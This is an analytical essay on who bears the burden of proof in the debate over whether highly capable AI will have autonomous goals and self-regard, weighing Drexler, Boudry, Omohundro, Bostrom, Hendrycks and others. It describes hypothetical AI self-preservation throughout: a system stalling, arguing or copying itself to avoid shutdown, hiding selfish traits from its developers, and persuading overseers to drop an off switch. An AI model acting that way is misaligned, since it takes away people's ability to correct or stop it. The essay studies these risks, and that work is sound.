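# Who bears the burden of proof on whether capable AI will have goals and self-regard

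## What is being claimed, and what a burden of proof is

Some people who study AI predict that very capable systems will also have goals of their own and a concern for their own continuation. Others answer that capability, goals and self-concern go together in animals because animals evolved, and that anyone who expects the same of machines has to prove it. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to justify a claim. Each side tends to place that burden on the other.

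Suppose a laboratory has a system that can run a research project for a month, planning the experiments, writing the code, checking the results and redoing work that looks wrong. The laboratory decides to switch it off before the project is finished, and two staff members disagree about whether it will mind. The predictor thinks it will. He argues that nothing can pursue a goal for a month without caring in some sense about reaching it, and that a system that cares will try to keep running. It may stall, argue or copy itself to another machine. The doubter thinks it will stop the way a calculator stops. Each asks the other to prove their case, and they get no further.

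Both sides have been argued in print. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes the doubter's case: people should expect no instinct for self-preservation in AI unless they let systems evolve through blind natural selection. Today's AI development, it argues, looks more like the breeding of domestic animals, with human designers choosing which systems "reproduce". The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), thinks that evolution has also shaped what people expect, since every intelligence they have known arose through biology. He calls the alternative "responsive agency", which means applying intelligence to a task when someone asks for it, without autonomous goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, makes the predictor's case. It argues that agency is part of how AI systems can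 become more intelligent at all, just as the agency of organisms drove the growth of intelligence in nature.

### Capability, goals and self-regard

Capability means how well a system performs difficult tasks, regardless of why it performs them. This definition leaves open whether a capable system has goals of its own. If someone instead defines intelligence as skill in pursuing one's own goals, then every intelligent system has its own goals by definition, and the two people in the laboratory have learned nothing new about their machine.

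An autonomous goal is an aim that a system pursues across situations without anyone having assigned it for the task at hand. The month-long project does not count, because somebody assigned it, and neither do the steps toward completing it. *Agency in Humans and AI* is surely right that solving a problem requires finding and starting the plans and sub-goals that lead to the result, as well as understanding the task. But a sub-goal such as getting more computing time still belongs to the assigned project. It would become an autonomous goal if the system kept collecting computing time in its next project, where nobody had asked for it and the work did not need it.

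The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" covers two quite different things. *What Does AI Want?* describes the goals of evolved creatures as fixed drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, and the goals of digital systems as narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. An autonomous goal, as defined above, lies between the two because it must persist across contexts but need not come with a self or an urge to survive. This definition leaves open whether a system with such goals would also try to preserve itself, whereas Boudry's description of evolved goals already includes an urge to survive.

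Self-regard is a system's concern for its own continuation or interests. A system can have it without feeling anything, as long as its choices favour its own survival. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two forms of this concern. Humans often seem to value their survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, and still protect itself because it can do more for its goal if it continues to exist. In the laboratory, a system that valued its own existence would resist the switch even after the project was finished, whereas one that protected itself only for the sake of the project would then have no reason to resist. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the wider idea that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means.

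### How strong the link is

In this report, the "co-occurrence claim" is the prediction that highly capable AI will also have autonomous goals and self-regard. People who make this claim can mean very different things.

A necessary link holds in every possible capable system, just as every widow must have been married. A default link appears under ordinary methods of development unless someone acts to prevent it, as iron rusts in the rain unless someone paints it. A contingent link appears only under particular training, design or use, as a dog brings in the newspaper only if someone has taught it to.

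How much a predictor has to prove depends on whether he claims that the link between capability and goals is necessary, default or contingent. A single capable system without goals would refute a necessary link. It would do much less damage to the claim of a default link, since its builders may have prevented it from having goals. One system that acquired goals under some particular training is enough to establish a contingent link. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who says that a theorist who declares something impossible, when it is not obviously so, "owes us an argument". By that standard, a predictor who says that no capable system could lack goals has to argue for it.

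Well-known versions of the prediction are more modest. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI, which Bostrom reports he meant as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This closely matches the definition of a default link. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced systems are likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals. A doubter can refute the claim that capability requires goals by describing a capable system without goals that somebody could build, but this does not show what ordinary development will produce.

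### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Both sides appeal to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about calculating the digits of pi.

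He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a note that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal.

If any final goal can go with high intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then intelligence does not by itself make a machine value its existence for its own sake. Drexler, who also treats intelligence and goals as orthogonal, can use this against someone who predicts that capable AI will have self-regard. But the thesis does not rule out self-regard as a means to another goal, because a machine that cares only about counting grains of sand has a reason to keep existing until it has counted them all.

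The thesis also doesn't address whether a capable system will have goals in the first place, because every point on Bostrom's graph represents an agent that already has one. Nor does it settle which goals are likely. Even if goals and intelligence are logically independent, ordinary training could still repeatedly produce capable systems with similar goals. The predictor and the doubter can therefore both accept the whole thesis and still disagree.

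### Three senses of "burden of proof"

A burden of proof is a way of coping with uncertainty. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, calls the idea familiar and powerful. Walton (2014), in *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation*, based a general account of reasoning on how courts use it. His opening chapter, *Introduction to Basic Concepts and Methods*, gives the example of an old crime without witnesses, where most of the evidence has disappeared. The court must still decide, and a burden of proof lets it do so without removing all doubt. On Walton's account, the burden determines when a person must support a claim with an argument and how strong that argument must be. These are separate duties, and decisions about what to do add another.

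In a discussion, the burden of proof is the duty to give reasons, which Aijaz and colleagues call a dialectical burden. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct does not normally have to defend the claim, but someone who rejects it can expect to be asked why. The duty can pass from one person to another during the discussion. In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno (2010) explain that at a trial the burden of producing evidence can move back and forth between the parties, while the burden of persuading the court stays with the same party throughout. Scientists follow a similar but looser practice. A chemist who reports a new reaction shows her data, and a colleague who suspects a dirty flask then has to say why. A company applying to sell a new drug submits its trial results, and if a reviewer finds signs of liver damage in them, the company has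 to respond.

How much evidence a belief requires is a separate question. A person can have a duty to hold good grounds for a belief without having a duty to state them. Aijaz and colleagues compare this to a foreign visitor to the United States, who needs a visa at all times but has to show it only at the airport. Courts require stronger proof for some cases than for others. Most civil claims need a preponderance of the evidence, some need clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

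Science has no such fixed scale, and one medical case shows what can go wrong when scientists treat a theory as the default. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence in 1983 that a bacterium was involved. That year a national conference rejected Marshall's study, one of only eight it turned down out of sixty-seven submissions. In 1988 they ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics against the standard treatment, which gave a clear result, but the US National Institutes of Health accepted antibiotics as the default therapy only in 1994. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that the profession had put too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory. In their view, when people are after the truth, each side owes reasons for what it claims, and one side wins by default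 only in special cases.

Aijaz and colleagues agree as far as belief is concerned. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one, so evidence that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and neither can face a stricter standard. A pharmacologist who only wants to know whether a drug works must weigh favourable and unfavourable trials by the same rules. Likewise, the doubter in the laboratory may suspend judgement, but if she believes that the system will stop quietly, she needs evidence for that belief just as he does for his. The two claims may differ in their priors, the probabilities they have before the evidence in question comes in. But he does not face a stricter standard just because his claim is "positive". Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) observe in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* that simple logic turns any positive claim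 into a negative one. For example, "every capable system will have goals" is the same statement as "there will be no capable system without goals".

When a decision depends on the answer, the burden of proof can fall more heavily on one side, because one mistake may do far more harm than the opposite one. A company must show that a new drug works and is acceptably safe before selling it. The regulator does not have to show that the drug is harmful, and nobody may sell it while the evidence remains unclear. Pigliucci and Boudry (the latter also writes about AI's goals) call this kind of duty a prudential burden and illustrate it with food additives. A scientist who only wants to know whether an additive is safe can start without favoring either answer, but someone asking for the sake of public health has reason to demand stronger evidence for "safe".

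Such a burden can bind a person who has no opinion on the facts. In an example that Dare and Kingsbury use, a householder offers a handyman a ladder to clean the gutters. The handyman should stay on the ground until he has good evidence that the ladder will hold him, and he can do so without believing that it will break. Criminal courts similarly treat an accused person as innocent until the prosecution has proved its case, without taking a view on what she did. A New Zealand court dismissed a possession charge against a man after police had found marijuana in his pocket, because the search had been illegal. A virologist who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen must first satisfy a safety committee, however confident she is in her methods.

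The predictor and the doubter have been arguing about several questions at once. It may be reasonable for the predictor to speak first, because he raised the subject, and for both to need equally good grounds for their beliefs. It may also be reasonable for the laboratory to require a working off switch before anyone starts the system, whether the predictor or the doubter has the better argument.

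### Arguing about who must argue

People can argue endlessly about who bears the burden of proof without getting closer to settling their disagreement. The legal scholar Richard Gaskins, whose book prompted Solum's article, thought this was making public debate worse. He saw more and more of it take the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Walton and Macagno contrast this with a reply by Ronald Allen, a scholar of evidence law. Allen argued that trials have precise standards of proof that everyone knows in advance, so the parties have a fair way to decide a case that nobody can settle with certainty.

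Nobody has laid down such rules outside a courtroom, and Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected that scholars of argument had applied the legal notion to ordinary conversation too hastily. Aijaz and colleagues report that Hahn and Oaksford would also argue that there can be no burden of proof without a standard of proof. Walton and Macagno answer that legal and everyday arguments share a structure. In both, something has to remove the doubt that started the exchange, and if the parties do not agree at the outset on what that is, they may shift the burden back and forth indefinitely. This answer shows how a burden could work in conversation, but it helps less with the dispute about AI, where the parties have not agreed on what would remove the doubt. Heck (2017), answering a reader's question on AskPhilosophers, suspected that philosophers who dispute the burden are usually disputing which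 view is more plausible to begin with, and this is true of much of the dispute about AI.

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore gave an example, which Walton and Macagno discuss at length, that shows how to find the burden of proof when no judge has assigned it. A man wants a friend to invest in his property, and a third person opposes the investment. The friend will invest only if he becomes convinced that the investment will pay. If he remains in doubt, he keeps his money, so the owner loses and the opponent may win without saying anything. Wigmore therefore described the burden of proof as the risk of non-persuasion. The head of the laboratory is in the friend's position, except that nobody has said what she will do if she remains in doubt. The burden is on the predictor if she will go on running such systems as before, and on the doubter if she will keep them off until someone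 has shown that they stop on command.

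## The case for putting the burden on those who predict goals and self-regard

The case for putting the burden on those who predict goals and self-regard starts from the claim that evidence from living creatures does not carry over to machines. There is a lot of that evidence, since every creature they have seen solve a hard problem, from a crow to a chess champion, also looks after itself. The fullest version of the case is Drexler's essay setting out responsive agency, which he revised in January 2026 and renamed *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, Drexler calls the expectation that intelligent systems will behave like animals the "creature frame". He prefers a "resource frame", in which people can shape and direct intelligence much as they do electricity.

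### From animals to machines

Drexler points out that the evolution that produced every known intelligence works on whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing passes on no genes, and every living thing comes from an unbroken chain of DNA copying billions of years long. Survival was therefore necessary for any other trait to be passed on, and animals have their mental abilities because those abilities helped their ancestors survive and breed, or came along with something that did.

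AI developers select for performance rather than survival. During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Developers repeat this many times. They also choose between network designs, training procedures and datasets according to how well the resulting models perform. They don't reward a model for having kept itself in existence at any of these levels. Drexler concludes that animal drives are a poor guide to what AI will have by default.

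If Drexler is right, intelligence and self-preservation go together in animals because selection favored both, not because intelligence brings self-preservation with it. Similarly, everyone who finishes a marathon is fit and wears a number because the race requires both, but a visitor who had never seen fit people anywhere else might think that fitness brings numbers with it. Adding more species to the evidence would not help much, because the same kind of selection shaped them all.

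Boudry's premise about animals and his description of what training rewards are both sound, but a selection process can produce wants that are not its target. In his Human Progress essay on HAL 9000, Boudry himself explains that organisms do not explicitly want to spread their genes. Evolution favoured the copying of genes, and it produced creatures that want food, status and safety because such wants usually led to more copies. So even if survival is not part of the training objective, training could produce a drive to survive if that drive regularly improved the score. It is hard to see how a wish to live would help a model predict the next word of an encyclopaedia, but other kinds of training may be different.

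Drexler's other contrasts between evolution and AI development give his conclusion less support. A failed organism contributes nothing to later ones, whereas gradient descent uses information from every failed state. Research groups can also copy each other's inventions, while bats cannot copy birds' wings. These differences make AI development faster, but they would speed up the spread of a survival drive just as they would any other trait. Luc Steels, an AI researcher who has warned about evolving AI with the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry as co-authors, draws the opposite lesson from much the same contrast. AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes him as finding the potential speed "deeply alarming".

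### What organisms need and AI can do without

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler lists five features that organisms cannot do without and AI can.

| Feature | Why organisms need it | How AI can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A species persists only through it | People can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Organisms must grow, heal and learn | People can update the system from outside |
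| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | People can start the system when they need it |
| Acting on the world | An organism must act to survive | The system can persist without acting, and respond without initiating anything |
| Goal-directedness | All of an organism's abilities serve its fitness | The system can have learned patterns of goal-directed behaviour without autonomous goals |

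The list is a good answer to the claim that intelligence requires these features, but a weaker guide to what developers will build. Developers may give their systems continuity or a habit of acting unprompted because customers find these useful, just as most new cars have air conditioning even though a car can run without it.

Drexler accepts that long, complex work will require lasting memory and accumulated skill, but he denies that it requires a lasting self. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a system share updates based on what each has encountered, so knowledge can last even if no individual copy does. Many current products also combine dozens of models that start up for one small job and then stop, and it is hard to say which part of such a product would be trying to preserve itself.

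Drexler also thinks that responsive agency is enough for very large undertakings, because human organisations already divide their work in a suitable way. In the month-long research project, one model would draft several plans, others would criticise them, and the head of the laboratory would choose one. Further models would then carry out limited pieces of the plan on a fixed budget, while others checked the results. None of these models needs to want the project finished. Drexler says that the arrangement deals with some failures and leaves others unaddressed. A laboratory in a hurry might also prefer to hand the whole month to a single agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about his earlier model of AI as a collection of services, arguing that advanced AI need not consist of agents but that there may be pressures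 in that direction.

### Breeders of dogs and breeders of AI

Like Boudry, Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. Farmers bred cattle to be docile and productive, and a modern dairy cow gives far more milk than its wild ancestors but depends on people to manage it. Similarly, developers keep the AI systems that people find useful and pleasing. Drexler is not entirely reassured by this, because a system bred to please people could do great harm by pleasing them, as social media already does by holding their attention with divisive material.

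In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) develop the comparison at greater length. They treat control over reproduction as the defining feature of domestication. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or keep it from breeding, so aggressive dogs tend to leave fewer descendants. Companies similarly have reason to drop a model that defies its users. Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill.

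The comparison with dogs supports less than it seems to, because breeding made dogs gentle with people but not indifferent to their own lives. A spaniel still runs from a fire. Taken alone, the example suggests that AI would be gentle with people and still want to survive. Someone who doubts that AI will want to survive must add that wolves had a survival drive before anyone bred them, whereas an untrained network has none. Developers therefore have no such drive to remove unless training adds one.

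In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry about both. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reports their objection that farmers select for traits that do not affect control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what let people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond the best human players, without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it would have been just as easy to control if it had strongly wanted to survive.

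Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) observe in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI also have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find by testing. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what its breeder is looking for, and it could then hide any trait that would get it rejected. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system that is already selfish would have a motive to hide its selfishness, so concealment cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They are right, so concealment matters only if self-regard has some other source.

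### Foundational drives and contingent agency

Drexler accepts that AI can have goals, but says it will not have foundational drives by default. A foundational drive organises everything else about a creature, as survival and reproduction shaped every feature of animals. "Contingent agency", by contrast, is goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular conditions of training, design or use. It can come from reinforcement learning, from training on records of human behaviour, from a developer building a system to hold on to its goals, or from a company setting one to maximise profit. The distinction matters to Drexler because people can change training methods, designs and laws, whereas a drive that belonged to intelligence itself would be much harder to counter.

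His argument is most vulnerable here. A drive's origin and depth determine whether it is foundational, but even a drive that isn't foundational will appear by default if its causes are common. Developers routinely train large language models on human text and commonly add reinforcement learning. If these methods produce self-regard, then ordinary development produces it. The predictor would then be right that capable AI has self-regard by default, though for the wrong reason.

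Boudry's position is harder to defend than Drexler's because it excludes more. Boudry holds that a desire for self-preservation must be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection, meaning selection without a breeder who foresees the results. Drexler lists other routes, and Boudry has to rule them all out. The two also differ on instrumental convergence. *The Resource Frame* accepts it for systems that really do pursue final goals, while Boudry considers the argument weak and speculative.

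*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning evolution. It treats every computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions. On this view, such a machine has no desires, however complicated its behaviour, and its apparent goals are a property of its training. Readers asked in the comments whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they do not, the argument would prove that people have no desires either. Animals have goals even though those goals came from evolution, so tracing a machine's apparent goals to its training does not show that it has none. The post is a much weaker challenge to those who predict goals than Drexler's argument.

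### Learning from human text

Drexler concedes that evolution influences language models indirectly, through what people have written. Novels, letters and histories are full of people who plead for their lives, hoard money and outwit their rivals. A model gets better at predicting such text by learning how these people think, and it can then behave like them when the context prompts it. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". It restores some of the relevance of the animal evidence, because a model can pick up evolved traits from text without having evolved itself.

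He answers that learned patterns depend on context, and that developers can modify them in ways that foundational drives would not allow. Boudry agrees that context matters. In Human Progress, he quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text to match, just as it would in a romance novel. Human writing also includes nurses who hand over to the next shift and clerks who close the file when told to, and a model can imitate them too. Learning from text makes a model capable of self-preserving behaviour, but does not determine how often that behaviour will appear.

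Boudry also argues that a model's deception is only apparent. A moth with misleading markings on its wings deceives predators in the full biological sense, because its genes spread if the trick works. Whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies, so in his words it has no "locus of interest". This may be a good reason to avoid the word "deception" for models, but it does not help the head of the laboratory, because her system could still copy itself to another machine while playing the part of HAL. Boudry partly accepts this. In the Human Progress essay, he advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, because role-play can have the same effects as deception.

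A pattern that appeared only in stories about rogue machines would not be an autonomous goal, because it would not persist across situations. Drexler's reply therefore works if the imitation stays within such contexts. Experiments would have to show whether it does, and he cites none that do.

### Training on long tasks

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Drexler emphasises that people outside the system specify the goal. He adds that a reward is a change to the system's parameters, not something the system could accumulate. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all, because the training compares strong moves with weak ones without comparing a system that looks for more games with one that sits idle.

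This is convincing for chess, but less so for a project that lasts a month. Suppose developers train a system on long projects during which servers crash, disks fill up and other programs take its computing time. Attempts in which the system saves its work, restarts itself and reserves a spare machine will succeed more often, so training will strengthen those habits. The system will learn to keep itself running even though nobody put survival into the objective. That is a modest form of self-regard, as a means to finishing the work. MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) makes a much more general claim of this kind, as its title indicates.

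Whether a system with such habits resists being switched off may depend on its training. If crashes were the only interruptions in its training, it may treat an instruction to stop as one more fault to work around. If its developers also rewarded it for stopping when told, it may learn to distinguish such an instruction from a fault. The example shows that reinforcement learning could produce self-regard, but not that the usual methods do.

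In the Human Progress essay, Boudry proposes that the goals people give to AI should apply only while the system is running and should always be subject to further instructions. Developers might add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. This is sensible engineering, but it is awkward for someone who denies that capable AI will have self-regard by default, because a penalty for resisting shutdown counteracts one of Omohundro's "basic drives". Boudry may regard the penalty as an extra precaution against something he does not expect, but it can only discourage resistance that developers notice.

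### Competition between companies

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives those who predict goals and self-regard an evolutionary argument that depends less on AI resembling animals. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI can meet these conditions, since agents can differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some products and abandon others. Web browsers already develop this way. People stopped using Internet Explorer, and Microsoft now bases its browser on the same technology as Chrome.

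Hendrycks calls an AI system "selfish" if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of people, whether or not it intends this. He expects competition to favour such systems. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so a company under pressure may do better with the first agent. An agent that persuades its overseers that an off switch is a needless liability may also stay in use longer.

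Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they reply that dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are far from selfish. In their view, selection by people with some foresight is not blind, even in a competitive market. Competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who do not want to crash, and flying has become much safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has a much wider range of uses and its makers understand less about how it works.

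Competition does not lead to selfishness as a general rule, but that leaves open what buyers of AI will favour. Airlines have a reason to compete on safety because passengers hear about crashes. A firm that buys an agent to do its accounts sees mainly whether the accounts get done, and it will prefer an agent that recovers from interruptions to one that gives up. It will also want the agent to stop when told, but it may not test this often. Buyers could therefore select for persistence without anyone wanting a machine that cares about itself. Hendrycks describes how such selection might work, partly through a story that he labels speculative, but he does not measure its strength. His argument makes it credible that competition leads to selfishness under some conditions, but he would need evidence about the actual market to show that it does so by default.

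Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves, varied and competed for computing power without any human supervision, those that were hardest to delete would spread. Boudry thinks it plausible that this will happen at some point, through accident or malice, though he does not expect it to end the world. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether a deployed system of agents contains a working evolutionary loop. Such an assessment could settle part of the dispute by measurement.

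### Unsupported or false

If Drexler is right about animals, the prediction that capable AI will have goals and self-regard is less well supported, but it hasn't been shown to be false. Similarly, learning that a thermometer is broken doesn't show that its reading is wrong. Anyone who based the prediction only on animals would need better evidence, such as an account of how building AI would produce goals and self-regard.

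Explaining why people make the inference has the same limit. According to evolutionary accounts reviewed in *The Embodied Hijack*, humans readily see agents when they are uncertain. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, finds an anthropomorphic bias in much of the speculation about the subject. Both may be right about the psychology, but people who are prone to seeing agents are sometimes right that one is there.

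People who predict goals and self-regard on the basis of human text, long tasks or competition do not rely on the comparison with animals alone. Drexler's argument from selection does not refute them, and his notes list similar ways contingent agency could arise. But describing a possible cause is easier than showing that it usually operates, so doubters can fairly ask how strong these effects are under ordinary methods of development.

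Drexler also predicts that responsive agency emerges naturally when developers train for task performance, and that foundational survival drives do not emerge by default. These claims about what training produces need evidence too, and the weakness of the animal analogy does not provide it. His description of the training objective gives them some support, though less for agents trained on long tasks than for models that only predict text. In the January revision, he adds that the burden is asymmetric, because his opponents need a claim about all sufficiently capable AI while he needs only some designs that avoid the problem. He would need much less evidence if his opponents were really making so broad a claim.

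## Whether the prediction must hold for every capable system

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler claims an asymmetry between his opponents' universal claim and the counterexamples to it. The universal claim is about "dangerous autonomous agency", and the counterexamples would be capable systems that stay "bounded and steerable".

Let C(x) mean that x is a sufficiently capable AI system, and D(x) that x develops dangerous autonomous agency. The two claims are then:

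- Drexler's opponents: ∀x (C(x) → D(x)), or "every capable system develops it".
- Drexler: ∃x (C(x) ∧ ¬D(x)), or "at least one capable system does not".

Drexler's logic is valid. Each claim is the negation of the other, and one counterexample is enough to refute the universal one. Whoever defends the universal claim therefore has to account for every capable system, while an opponent needs to find only one exception.

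His opponents can still dispute which systems are "sufficiently" capable. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does work that no unaided biologist could do, and nobody suspects it of wanting anything. If AlphaFold is capable enough to count, Drexler is right. His opponents can reply that they mean systems with general abilities, like the one in the laboratory that runs a research project for a month. This reply is fair if they say in advance how much generality they require. If they raise the requirement whenever someone produces a capable system without goals, no counterexample could disprove their prediction.

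A system can be bounded and steerable and still have goals. A guard dog on a chain still wants to bite strangers. Similarly, an AI system might have autonomous goals that its budget and permissions prevent it from pursuing. Such a system would serve Drexler's practical purpose, but the predictor could still count it as a capable system with goals. To refute the universal form of the co-occurrence claim, Drexler needs a capable system that has no such goals.

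### What his opponents claim

Drexler attributes the universal claim to the "creature frame" rather than to any particular author. Just before this, he complains that people who think in this frame turn conditional claims into unconditional ones and then object that those are false. He may be making the same mistake about his opponents, unless they mean all capable AI.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, comes close to claiming that the prediction holds for every capable system. Unless "explicitly counteracted", he writes, the drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He means that every design has the tendency, but he leaves room for people to remove it. He also expects "almost all systems" to protect their utility functions, the measures of what they are trying to achieve, but discusses exceptions that will want to change theirs. Benson-Tilsen and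 Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, similarly restate his claim as one about what advanced systems would do "by default".

A system carefully designed to have no such drives is therefore not a counterexample to Omohundro's claim, and he would regard it as a success. He and Drexler agree that safety takes deliberate design, but they disagree about what happens without it. Refuting Omohundro would require an advanced system that lacked the drives even though its makers had done nothing to prevent them.

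In Self-Aware Systems' *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (2009), Omohundro expects a chess robot to resist being turned off unless someone designs it very carefully. Ordinary chess programs stop when the user closes the window, and nobody had to take special care to make them do so, so they would refute his claim if it covered them. A more charitable reading is that he means a machine that understands what its switch does, since his paper is about systems that model and improve themselves.

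The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" could also make the claim impossible to refute. If a doubter finds an advanced system without the drives, a predictor might answer that its developers must have counteracted them somehow. The predictor should be able to name what the developers did, just as someone who says that iron rusts unless painted can point to the paint on a bridge that hasn't rusted.

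Bostrom makes a more guarded claim in his thesis of instrumental convergence. He claims only that the same means help with "a wide range of final goals", and that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. He compares this to filing a tax return, which most people have reason to do whatever else they want. A hermit with no income may have no reason to file, but that exception doesn't refute a claim about most people. The thesis also covers only agents that already have final goals. Drexler complains that many discussions drop this condition and apply the thesis to any sufficiently intelligent system.

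In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the argument into premises and assigns each a probability. One capable system without goals would refute a claim about every capable system, but it could at most lower some of Carlsmith's probabilities.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are a little more careful than the book's universal-sounding title suggests. They expect a desire for undivided control of resources to appear in "just about any intelligence" that understands its environment and its own place there well enough. But they stress the word "almost" when they say certain means are useful for almost any goal, because they think a superhuman AI that cared deeply about people is possible. They also say superintelligent systems can end up with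 an enormous variety of final goals, "at least if they're built with current methods". They are therefore claiming a very strong default link between capability and goals, which a system without goals built by some other method would not refute.

Of the works discussed so far, *Agency in Humans and AI* fits Drexler's description best, because it treats agency as part of how AI can become more intelligent at all. His asymmetry answers that kind of claim well. The table compares this claim with the others.

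| Claim | Strength of the link | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every capable AI develops dangerous autonomous agency (the claim Drexler attributes to his opponents) | Necessary | A proof that capability requires such agency | One capable system without it |
| Omohundro: advanced AI of any design has certain drives unless someone counteracts them | Default | The drives appearing across many designs whose makers took no precautions | An advanced design that lacks the drives though nobody acted to remove them |
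| Bostrom: many agents with final goals will seek the same means | Conditional on having final goals | Reasons or cases that cover a wide range of goals | A showing that the means help with only a few goals |
| Carlsmith: power-seeking AI is a danger with some stated probability | Probable, to the stated degree | Evidence that supports the probability of each premise | No single case, though evidence can lower the estimate |
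| Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It: just about any superintelligence from current methods will seek resources and survival | Default, with few exceptions | Current methods repeatedly producing such systems | Superintelligent systems from current methods that mostly do not seek them |
| Drexler, in *The Resource Frame*: some capable systems stay bounded and steerable | No link in at least some cases | One such system | A proof that no such system is possible |

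One well-behaved architecture cannot establish Drexler's other prediction, about what emerges by default, just as one healthy smoker doesn't show that smoking is safe.

### How the asymmetry reverses

Suppose that a single system with autonomous goals and self-regard could do serious harm. A pessimist then does not have to believe that every capable system will have them. He only has to believe that somebody will build one that does. An optimist who is sure that no such harm will happen has to believe that none will have them, out of all the systems that companies, governments and hobbyists ever build. If B(x) means that somebody will build x, the claims become:

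- The pessimist: ∃x (B(x) ∧ C(x) ∧ D(x)).
- The optimist: ∀x ((B(x) ∧ C(x)) → ¬D(x)).

Now the optimist is making the universal claim, and one counterexample would refute it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises a worry that a single system could confirm, since it describes how "one or more rogue AIs" could threaten humanity. The paper adds that someone might release a self-preserving system on purpose, for profit, out of malice or in the hope that machines will replace people.

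The reversal depends on the premise that one system is enough, and the pessimist has to argue for that premise. One burglar does not make a crime wave, but one leaked sample of smallpox might start an epidemic. Whether a system with its own goals is more like the burglar or the smallpox depends on what it can do and who can stop it. The optimist can also drop the universal claim and say only that such systems will be rare and that people will contain them, but then she has to show that people can contain them.

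A small risk per system can make at least one bad outcome likely when there are many systems. Suppose fifty laboratories independently build one capable system each, and each system has a 2% chance of having autonomous goals. The chance that none of the fifty has such goals is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%, even though each laboratory can truthfully say that its own system almost certainly has no such goals. An optimist could be 99% sure that none of the fifty has autonomous goals only if the chance for each system were about 1 in 5,000 or lower.

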